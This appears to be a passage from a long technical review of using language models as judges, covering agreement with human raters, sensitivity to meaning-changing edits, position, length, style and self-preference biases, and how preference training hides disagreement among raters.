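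Reasoning helped considerably. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96% of the JudgeBench labels even with its reasoning off, though Norman and colleagues used an easier scoring rule, with one verdict per pair. The best judges have become very good where correctness can be checked.

Weaker judges are limited mainly by what they know. When Tan and colleagues had models answer the questions themselves, the models scored about as well as they had as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Mathematics was easier to judge than to solve, but code was harder. GPT-4o scored 58.9% as a solver and 75.0% as a judge in mathematics, compared with 73.8% and 59.5% in coding. Claude's judging score fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when the researchers rebuilt the test from its own right and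 wrong answers, which limited the test to questions it couldn't answer consistently. A developer who has a model grade its own answers to hard questions faces the same difficulty.

Success on ordinary preferences carries over only partly to other tests. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested reward models alongside judges, and a reward model from the Skywork series scored 94.0% on RewardBench but 71.1% on JudgeBench. Such scores depend on imperfect benchmark labels, and a member of the paper's team rechecked 163 disputed items by hand.

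Judges have an easier task when the prompt includes the correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) asked 54 models to compare 1,994 responses with reference answers. Three trained annotators did the same, giving each response 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. Correlation alone would pass a judge whose scores rise and fall with the annotators' but are always too low. In the paper's illustration, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The researchers therefore also compared each judge's kappa with the annotators' kappa among themselves, which averaged 0.801.

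On this test, 27 of the 54 models reached the human level, including four that agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with one another. Passing judges had kappas between 0.753 and 0.813, while GPT-4o failed with 0.728. The count depends on the narrow cut-off used, since 33 models would have passed under a looser but still conventional one and only 18 under a tighter one. Still, many judges came close to trained annotators, and several were small enough to run cheaply.

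Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, 0.813, but came last of 21 models on JudgeBench with 0.271. With a reference answer in the prompt, Mixtral only had to decide whether two texts had the same meaning, whereas on JudgeBench it had to work out which answer was right. Agreement can also vary within a single study. The judge in *KoAGE* had a kappa of 0.85 when the answer was a word and 0.57 when it was a definition.

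### Does the verdict change when the quality does?

A judge's verdict on the answer about cooking an egg shouldn't change if "About ten minutes" becomes "Roughly ten minutes", but it should change if the answer becomes "About two minutes". Most tests of judges make only the first kind of change, which preserves the meaning, so a judge that gave every answer a 6 would pass them.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how a judge responds to two kinds of edit. Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should affect it. A good judge needs both to be high. Neither value limits the other, so a judge that always gives a 6 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

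Researchers tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims widened what they covered, such as changing "this basin" to "all basins". Others made the claims more confident, such as by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Control edits changed only the format, the tone or the order of clauses. Three human annotators labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators read it as intended, and dropped two kinds of padding edits because the annotators disagreed on them too often. That left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

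Seven judges graded the sentences on a scale. For each judge, the researchers set how far a grade had to move to count as a changed verdict, keeping S at 0.90 or above. On average, the judges ignored nearly all the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the overclaims (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561. All seven detected wider coverage more often than greater confidence, with average rates of 0.383 and 0.262. They detected removed hedges least often, at 0.210.

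These numbers shouldn't be taken as the rate at which judges miss flaws in general, because the study covers only one quality, overclaiming, and its judges are mostly small or inexpensive models. Requiring high invariance also lowers R, since a setting that reacted to smaller changes in the grades would catch more overclaims but also flag more harmless edits. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, which would make R look lower than it is. The abstract also reports that asking models for accuracy affects coverage and confidence in opposite directions, but the results section lists that experiment as not done. The main finding, that ignoring irrelevant changes is no evidence that a judge notices relevant ones, is more solid.

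Chen and colleagues also asked how much of a benchmark can be matched without understanding the answers. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, then tested them on held-out pairs. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. They matched 62.4% on RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time. They matched only 54.7% on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of both responses.

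Surface features give a higher baseline than chance. When ties are dropped, two experts agree on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, only about 14 points more than a program that uses surface features and can't follow the text. This doesn't prove that judges rely on those features. People may prefer longer or better formatted answers, and those answers may also be better. But a judge could get a good part of its agreement from surface features, and the agreement figure would look the same.

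### What an agreement figure licenses

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar chance-corrected measure, next to raw agreement and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report any preference for a position.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, at temperature 0 and without stored responses.
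4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge repeats itself almost perfectly (above 0.95), confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The list takes little effort to follow and would have caught the faults in Qwen 3 8B. Given the paper's own figures, the first check should also require that both measures cover the same items and that the report state how ties were handled. The list also lacks a test of sensitivity. A judge could pass all five checks and still give the same score to a cautious claim and an inflated one. Chen and colleagues would add edits in both directions and the score of a predictor that uses only surface features.

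A judge that matches human agreement on these terms can reasonably stand in for one more rater from the same group, on similar questions and with the same labels. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which of two drafts such raters would prefer. This agreement doesn't justify using the judge to check facts, because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Mixtral's results also show that success with a reference answer doesn't carry over to questions without one. The second premise has to be tested separately for each quality that matters. For instance, a hospital that wants a judge to catch overconfident advice could take a few hundred real answers, remove the warnings from half of them, have clinicians confirm which ones got worse, and count how often the judge's score falls.

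## Preferences for position, length, style and related models

A judge's errors can favour one model over another when they depend on a feature that is more common in that model's answers. For example, a judge that gives higher scores to answers with bold headings will favour whichever model uses more of them.

A judge is biased if its verdict changes with a feature that should not matter, when the quality of the answers stays the same. Some verdicts change by chance, so a test has to subtract those changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each original prompt to a judge twice, then sent an edited version and compared how often the verdict changed. If repeating the prompt changes 4% of the verdicts and the edit changes 10%, the edit accounts for 6 points, which they call the excess. They count an excess as bias only when it is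 clearly above 5 points.

Quality is easy to hold fixed when testing for position bias, because swapping two answers changes neither of them. It is harder with length and formatting, which can affect how useful an answer is. In the egg example, answer B is longer because it explains how to cool the egg, which a beginner may need. Numbered steps help someone reading in a kitchen but annoy someone listening to a voice assistant. A preference for such features is a bias only if it exceeds their value to the reader. Researchers therefore either keep the content the same and change only its presentation, or compare the judge's preferences with those of human raters.

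### Position

To measure position effects, an evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the swap. Net position bias is how far the first slot's share of all wins is from 50%.

A judge can have no net bias toward either slot and still change its verdict when the answers swap places. If it compares 100 pairs in both orders, it gives 200 verdicts. On 80 pairs, it might pick the same answer both times, so the first slot wins once per pair. On another 10 it might pick the first slot both times, and on the last 10 the second slot both times. The first slot then wins 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 verdicts, so the net bias is zero, although the judge flipped on 20% of the pairs. If it had picked the first slot both times on all 20 of those pairs, the flip rate would be the same, but the first slot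 would have won 60% of the verdicts.

If a judge picks the first slot in both orders on a share f of pairs and the second slot in both orders on a share s, the flip rate is f + s and the net bias towards the first slot is (f − s)/2. In the multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges comparing answers for relevance picked the first slot in both orders on 17.9% of pairs and the second on 2.9%. For naturalness, the shares were 13.2% and 8.6%. The flip rates are almost equal, at 20.8% for relevance and 21.8% for naturalness, but the net bias is about three times as large for relevance.

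This explains much of the apparent conflict between recent results. Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges, 13 of which had a net bias of 5 points or less. One of those 13, GPT-4o-mini, still flipped on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Another 2026 study, comparing crowd raters with experts, reports reversals on 24% to 45% of items.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders and without the option of a tie. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt. Each row below covers 1,200 pairs.

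| Judge and layout | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 136 | 148 | 23.7% | 0.5 points, to second |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 185 | 140 | 27.1% | 1.9 points, to first |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 101 | 482 | 48.6% | 15.9 points, to second |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 627 | 12 | 53.2% | 25.6 points, to first |

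GPT-OSS-120b would pass almost any test of net position bias, but nearly a quarter of its verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Moving the article could also reverse the direction of a judge's bias, because in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever response was next to the article.

Judges seem to rely on position when they must pick a winner and have little else to separate the answers. The summaries in this experiment were close in length and content. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges that report a probability with each verdict. Across most of their edits, 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence flipped, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%. Similar wording alone doesn't predict the flips, though. The pairs that flipped averaged 0.876 on a similarity scale where identical texts score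 1, and the consistent pairs averaged 0.868.

Newer judges show less position bias when one answer is clearly stronger. Lukassen and colleagues found a position excess of at most 6 points in five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But all eight of the "typed decision models" they tested showed the bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. These models return a probability for each option instead of writing text, which makes them about 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges.

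Order can also matter when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the rubric lists its options in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked several answers to each prompt, first with the rubric's options in a fixed order and again with their order balanced. The top answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the smallest average bias in the study.

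### What judging in both orders costs

If one answer is better, a judge that flips gives one right verdict and one wrong one. A flip rate of 24% therefore limits the judge's average accuracy in single calls to 88%, and a rate of 53% limits it to about 73%.

Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Comparing every pair of ten models on 80 prompts takes 3,600 calls in one order and 7,200 in both. Pairs whose verdict flips with the order produce no winner, so each winner takes about 2.6 calls at a flip rate of 24% and about 4.3 at 53%.

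The gain from swapping the order of the responses varies by judge. In Soumik (2026), *Judging the Judges*, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with MT-Bench raters by 4.7 points. Some of this may come from recording more ties, since the human labels also include ties. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores using a small classifier to predict whether a swap would flip the verdict, based on the judge's internal activations during the first call. An accurate classifier could limit second calls to the doubtful pairs, but it needs access to those activations.

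Letting the judge declare a tie can reduce outright reversals but increase total disagreement between the two orders. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, Zarei and colleagues found that the tie option cut reversals from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But on another 26.4%, the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. The researchers got better results by splitting the comparison into four criteria and having the judge write an analysis of each summary before choosing. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with the same four-part comparison with neither. However, the judge named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and declared a tie in both orders in more than half.

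Randomizing the order of the two answers is often enough for ranking models. Each pair on which the judge follows position then becomes a coin toss. If swapping the order changes the verdict on 24% of pairs, a model that wins 60% of the other pairs can still expect to win 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.50, or 57.6%, overall. Random order doesn't correct for preferences about length, style or authorship, because a model's answers keep these traits in either position.

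### Length

A judge may choose longer answers because it overrates length or because the longer answers contain more. In the uncontrolled part of the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a consistent winner, although the two summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Zarei and colleagues then used a program to count the words in each draft and had the drafts revised until they were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, but the average difference was now about one word.

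Few benchmarks can make every model write to a word count, so some correct for length afterwards. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval in 2024. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and then asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. In simplified form, the regression is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bΔ

Here p is the probability that the new model beats the reference model, and Δ is the difference in length between their answers, in some standard unit. The coefficient b measures how much the verdict changes with length, and a measures the rest of the gap between the models. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, and the new model's answers are usually one unit longer. The formula predicts that the new model wins about 67% of those comparisons. Setting Δ to zero gives 55%, which is the length-controlled win rate.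 AlpacaEval's version also limits the influence of very large length differences and adds a term for the difficulty of each instruction.

The regression can't separate a from b unless the new model's answers are relatively short on some prompts. It also treats everything that correlates with length as bias. If a model writes longer answers because it includes more useful steps, the correction removes the credit for those steps too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the comparisons alone can't determine how much to remove.

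Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether length still matters. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with the largest value among their 21 judges being 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of answers of equal quality, where one answer had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. The model chose the more elaborate answer every time.

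Norman and colleagues studied answers that models had written naturally. A longer answer in such a pair may have more useful detail, but it may also repeat itself or go off topic. These effects can offset one another, so a judge that overrates elaborate wording may show little overall preference for length. Xu and colleagues isolated the bias by changing one feature and keeping the facts the same. The correlation from Norman and colleagues describes how often longer answers won in one set of answers. Length was also an imperfect measure of what influenced GPT-4o-mini's judgments, because the model penalised obvious filler.

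The near-zero correlations are suspicious. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. Chen and colleagues also found that surface features, including length, predict about two thirds of MT-Bench's human votes, so judges that agree with most of those votes should show some correlation with length. The two orders may have been combined incorrectly. If the length difference kept its original sign when the answers swapped places, the two halves of the data would cancel out for every judge. This explanation is a guess, but the correlations are weak evidence that length has stopped mattering.

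*PRIMEAPE* compares a judge's choices with those of human annotators. When the annotators called a pair a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

### Judges differ in what they reward

Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers that should tie. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a markup for headings, bold text and lists. In others, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share on which it preferred the other.

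| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

With only 50 length pairs, Claude's score is too close to zero to show that it prefers shorter answers, but the gap between Claude and Llama is large. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so even those that showed no preference for expanded answers could detect missing content.

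Markdown may make an answer easier to read. To check this, two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o chose it in 53%, close to the human figure. The check is small, but the gap between the other four judges and the people is too wide for readability alone to explain.

Some preferences have reversed over time. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 switched to the other answer more often than chance would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. Earlier tests usually padded only the worse answer, which makes a judge that dislikes padding look unbiased. The new behaviour may not be a fault. Both answers in these pairs were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so padding the clearer one may have made it worse.

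Preferences also vary within a specialised task. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, using a regression that held length and content constant. Researchers who voted on the answers slightly preferred a wider mix of sources but fewer citations. A typical increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The drop was 12.8 points for Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained for judging, while citation count had no clear effect on the verdicts of Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, but Skywork did not. Telling the judges not to favour length left at least 97% of verdicts unchanged.

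A developer could therefore raise a model's score by choosing a judge that favors its style. Reporting results from several judges makes this harder, but doesn't correct for biases they all share.

### Self-preference and quality

A judge model shows self-preference when it rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants. In an influential early study from 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested for this with news summaries written by people and by three models. They asked each model which summaries it had written and which were better. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise theirs, and 500 examples were enough to raise both models' accuracy above 90%. The better the models recognised their own summaries, the more they preferred them, which suggested a causal link.

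A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given language model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, and answers from a closely related model may too.

A high rate of choosing its own answers doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because those answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this difficulty by comparing answers of equal quality. Their procedure had four steps:

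1. Twenty models answered the same 100 instructions from AlpacaEval.
2. Two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 counted as equal.
3. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often its own answer won both times.
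4. Each model also compared equal answers by two other models, one of which the researchers had marked as the target. The share of pairs on which the target won both times served as the baseline.

Self-preference is the result of step 3 minus the result of step 4. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference of the 20 models, at 30.7 points. It consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9, meaning it chose other models' answers more often than the baseline would predict. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

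To see whether better judges are fairer, Yang and colleagues tested each model on 100 pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were roughly neutral. LongCat had both the highest accuracy, 87%, and the strongest self-preference. Greater capability doesn't remove the bias, but the published values don't show that it makes the bias worse. The correlation between accuracy and self-preference is only about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 models.

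The method has two weaknesses, both because it relies on outside judges to define equal quality. First, the judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Second, if the judges overrate Claude's style, Claude will seem to undervalue its own work. Three human experts supported the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of a set of difficult cases, which is reassuring but leaves room for error.

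Subtracting the baseline corrects for flipped verdicts but not for general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues describe it as removing those preferences. The target in each baseline pair is arbitrary, so across all such pairs it should win both times in half of the cases where the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore reflect a preference for its own answers as such or for a style it also happens to write in. Both have the same effect for someone reading a leaderboard, but they need different remedies.

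Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by asking the judge for a separate choice on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking a majority vote. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across four models, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three averaged about 19%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias.

### Other ways to separate favouritism from quality

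Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. If a model ranks its own answer first while outside judges rank the same answer third, quality can't explain the difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applied this test to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. For seven of the eight judges, the effect remained without the rubric.

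On hard questions, a model that has worked out a wrong answer may choose that answer again when judging, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using models of similar ability as stand-ins. On mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, measured self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, most of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Much, but not all, of what earlier studies called self-preference was therefore probably shared error.

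Evidence is mixed on whether hiding authors' names from a judge reduces bias. In the medical study, revealing the names reduced self-preference slightly, by about 8%, so hiding them offers little protection. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the displayed author and the real author independently, using texts matched for quality. The scores clearly depended on the displayed name but not detectably on the real author. A false or prominent label can evidently sway a judge, but removing labels does not remove any preference that comes from the text itself.

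### Related models and preference leakage

If judges are drawn to familiar text, they should also favour answers from models in the same family, meaning models that share a developer or an underlying model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured answers from their own family by about as much as they favoured their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared several Qwen-based judges that handle images as well as text, and nine of the 12 scores they gave one another showed a positive bias.

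The effect isn't universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test, used judges from the same families as some of the models it graded, and found no strong pattern of lower failure rates when judges graded models from their own family. The task may explain part of the difference, since a judge looking for unsafe content has less room for taste than one choosing the better explanation.

Preference leakage is harder to detect because the connection between the judge and the model it scores runs through training data. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model wrote. If the stronger model or a related one later acts as the judge, it may reward the style that the new model learned from that text. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes three such connections. The judge may be the same model that wrote the data, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong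 to the same family. Vicuna, for example, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so its high score from GPT-4 may partly reflect how well it copied the style of GPT-4's family.

A good test of whether a judge favors models trained on its text uses two copies of the same base model, one trained on text from model P and the other on text from model Q. P and Q then judge the same answers from the two copies. Suppose P gives the copy trained on its text a 58% win rate, while Q gives that copy only 47%. The 11-point gap can't come from answer quality, because both judges compared the same answers. It could still reflect P's general preferences, so the researcher should also measure how the two judges differ on answers from unrelated models. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial model, since most developers don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

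## How preference training hides disagreement among users

A judge with no bias about position, length, style or authorship would still give one verdict on the two egg answers, although the beginner wants the long one and the experienced cook wants the short one. Most preference training discards the record of who disagreed, so a single verdict can misrepresent users even if the raters represent them perfectly, as the argument for using judges assumes.

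### Mistakes and different wants

Two people may choose different answers because one overlooked an incorrect number, or because one had no opinion and clicked something to finish the task. They may also have read both answers carefully and want different things.

Adding raters reduces mistakes. If each rater independently finds the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of five finds it 94% of the time. But if 60% of users want a long answer and 40% want a short one, a panel of a thousand will almost certainly vote for the long one, and the 40% will be no better served than by a smaller panel.

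*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters differ in two large preference datasets, using individual votes that the datasets' creators had not previously published. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, choosing a winner or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

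They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
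|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans |
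| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled sum |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group |
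| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Two different algorithms for a problem in number theory |

Length is a factor in about 40% of the disagreements, so a judge that prefers long answers may suit some users and annoy others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve individual preferences or different readings of the prompt.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters, and their labels agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A rater who rejected the longer response may have done so for reasons other than its length. Strong clashes are also much rarer than the headline figures suggest. Raters diverged on 178 of the 500 MultiPref pairs used for testing, but only 74 pairs had raters with a significant preference on each side. For HelpSteer2, the numbers were 147 and 69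 out of 576. In another sample, from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five people were between calling a tie and picking a winner, so fewer than half involved opposite winners.

Some votes may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They also note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, in which case the developer should write a clearer question before concluding that people have different values. They accept that votes usually reflect real preferences when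 one response is clearly better.

Other evidence suggests that many people notice the same qualities in responses but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare pairs of responses overall and on single qualities, such as clarity or level of detail. On 21 pairs that judge models had disagreed on, the people agreed about the overall winner 57.6% of the time and about the single qualities 92.8% of the time.

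Judge models showed a similar pattern. Nineteen of them split 11 to 8 over two answers about home workouts, although all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other answer more insightful. But judges agreed much less on some important qualities. Two judges who chose different winners agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The same comparison can therefore involve both mistakes and different priorities, and the vote alone doesn't show which one decided it.

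### How the disagreement disappears

Suppose five raters compare the egg answers. Three are beginners and choose the long answer, while two are experienced cooks and choose the short one. Their disagreement can disappear as follows:

1. The developer takes a majority vote and stores the long answer as "chosen" and the short one as "rejected". A 5–0 vote would have produced the same record.
2. A reward model trains on this label. The training penalty, −log P(chosen beats rejected), keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so nothing in the record favours a moderate gap.
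3. The developer trains a language model on these rewards, which makes long answers more likely for beginners and cooks alike.
4. A judge built on that language model receives the two answers without knowing who asked, and names the long one as the winner.

Disagreement can disappear before training begins. Many preference datasets have only one rater per pair, so they can't show where raters would differ. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement.

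An obvious repair is to train on every vote. Take any two responses, A and B, and suppose 60% of raters choose A. If p is the reward model's probability that A wins, the average penalty is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest at p = 0.6, which the Bradley–Terry model produces when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This improves on the majority label because the gap now has a definite size.

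But the same gap can come from two very different groups. In one, everyone slightly prefers A and would choose it six times out of ten. In the other, 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If each person votes once, both groups produce a 60–40 split and a gap of 0.41. Giving everyone A would do little harm in the first group but would fail 40% of the people in the second. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

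Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models often failed to do even that. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset twice, first with majority labels and then with every vote. The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the response it favoured.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
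|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters diverged strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models' probabilities are almost the same for diverging pairs as for agreed pairs, whereas they would be well below those for agreed pairs if the models had learned to recognise disagreement. Training on every vote roughly halved the reward gaps, from about 1.3 to 0.7, for both agreed and diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities are 3 or 4 points lower for diverging pairs, but only about 2 points lower when the disagreement is strong.

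One possible reason is that an obvious difference between two responses can produce both a large reward gap and a split vote. If one response is seven times as long as the other, for example, the reward model has a clear feature to score and people have something to disagree about. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### What a judge does with a divided pair

Zhang and colleagues also tested a judge model with Arena-Hard's comparison prompt, which allows ties, and recorded how often the judge picked a winner.

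| Test pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge called ties more often when most raters had done so, so it could evidently detect when two responses were about equally good. On MultiPref, however, it named a winner as often when people were divided as when they agreed. The HelpSteer2 result is less clear. The judge named a winner about 7 percentage points less often on diverging pairs, but the test set had only 147 such pairs, so the difference could be chance. The difference also disappeared for strong disagreements.

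These percentages measure how often the judge named a winner, not whether the majority had chosen the same response, so they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that judges promote the majority's preference.

The researchers then looked at which kinds of response the judge favoured. For refusals, they used diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons with those that didn't, while plain statements that the model couldn't comply won only 22%. A developer who trains a model to refuse briefly would therefore lose points on prompts where people disagree about the right response.

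Ambiguous prompts raise a similar problem. If a user types "How long should I boil it?", a model can ask what "it" is, or cover eggs, potatoes and pasta in one reply. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score both kinds of response to underspecified prompts from the CocoNot test set, on a scale of 1 to 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and clarifying questions 6.94. The comparison didn't control for other differences between the replies, so some of the gap may reflect better writing or more useful content.

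People don't necessarily share this dislike of questions. In an experiment with 180 people making everyday decisions (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, *Is That Clear?*, 2026), participants felt better understood and more satisfied when the model asked clarifying questions first. But they also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. A judge that predicted satisfaction perfectly could therefore still reward behaviour that leaves users with more errors. Judges can also reward good questions in the right setting. In *CLAIM* (2026), which tests how well models clarify vague requests, GPT-5 and human raters both preferred a model trained to do this over most of its competitors.

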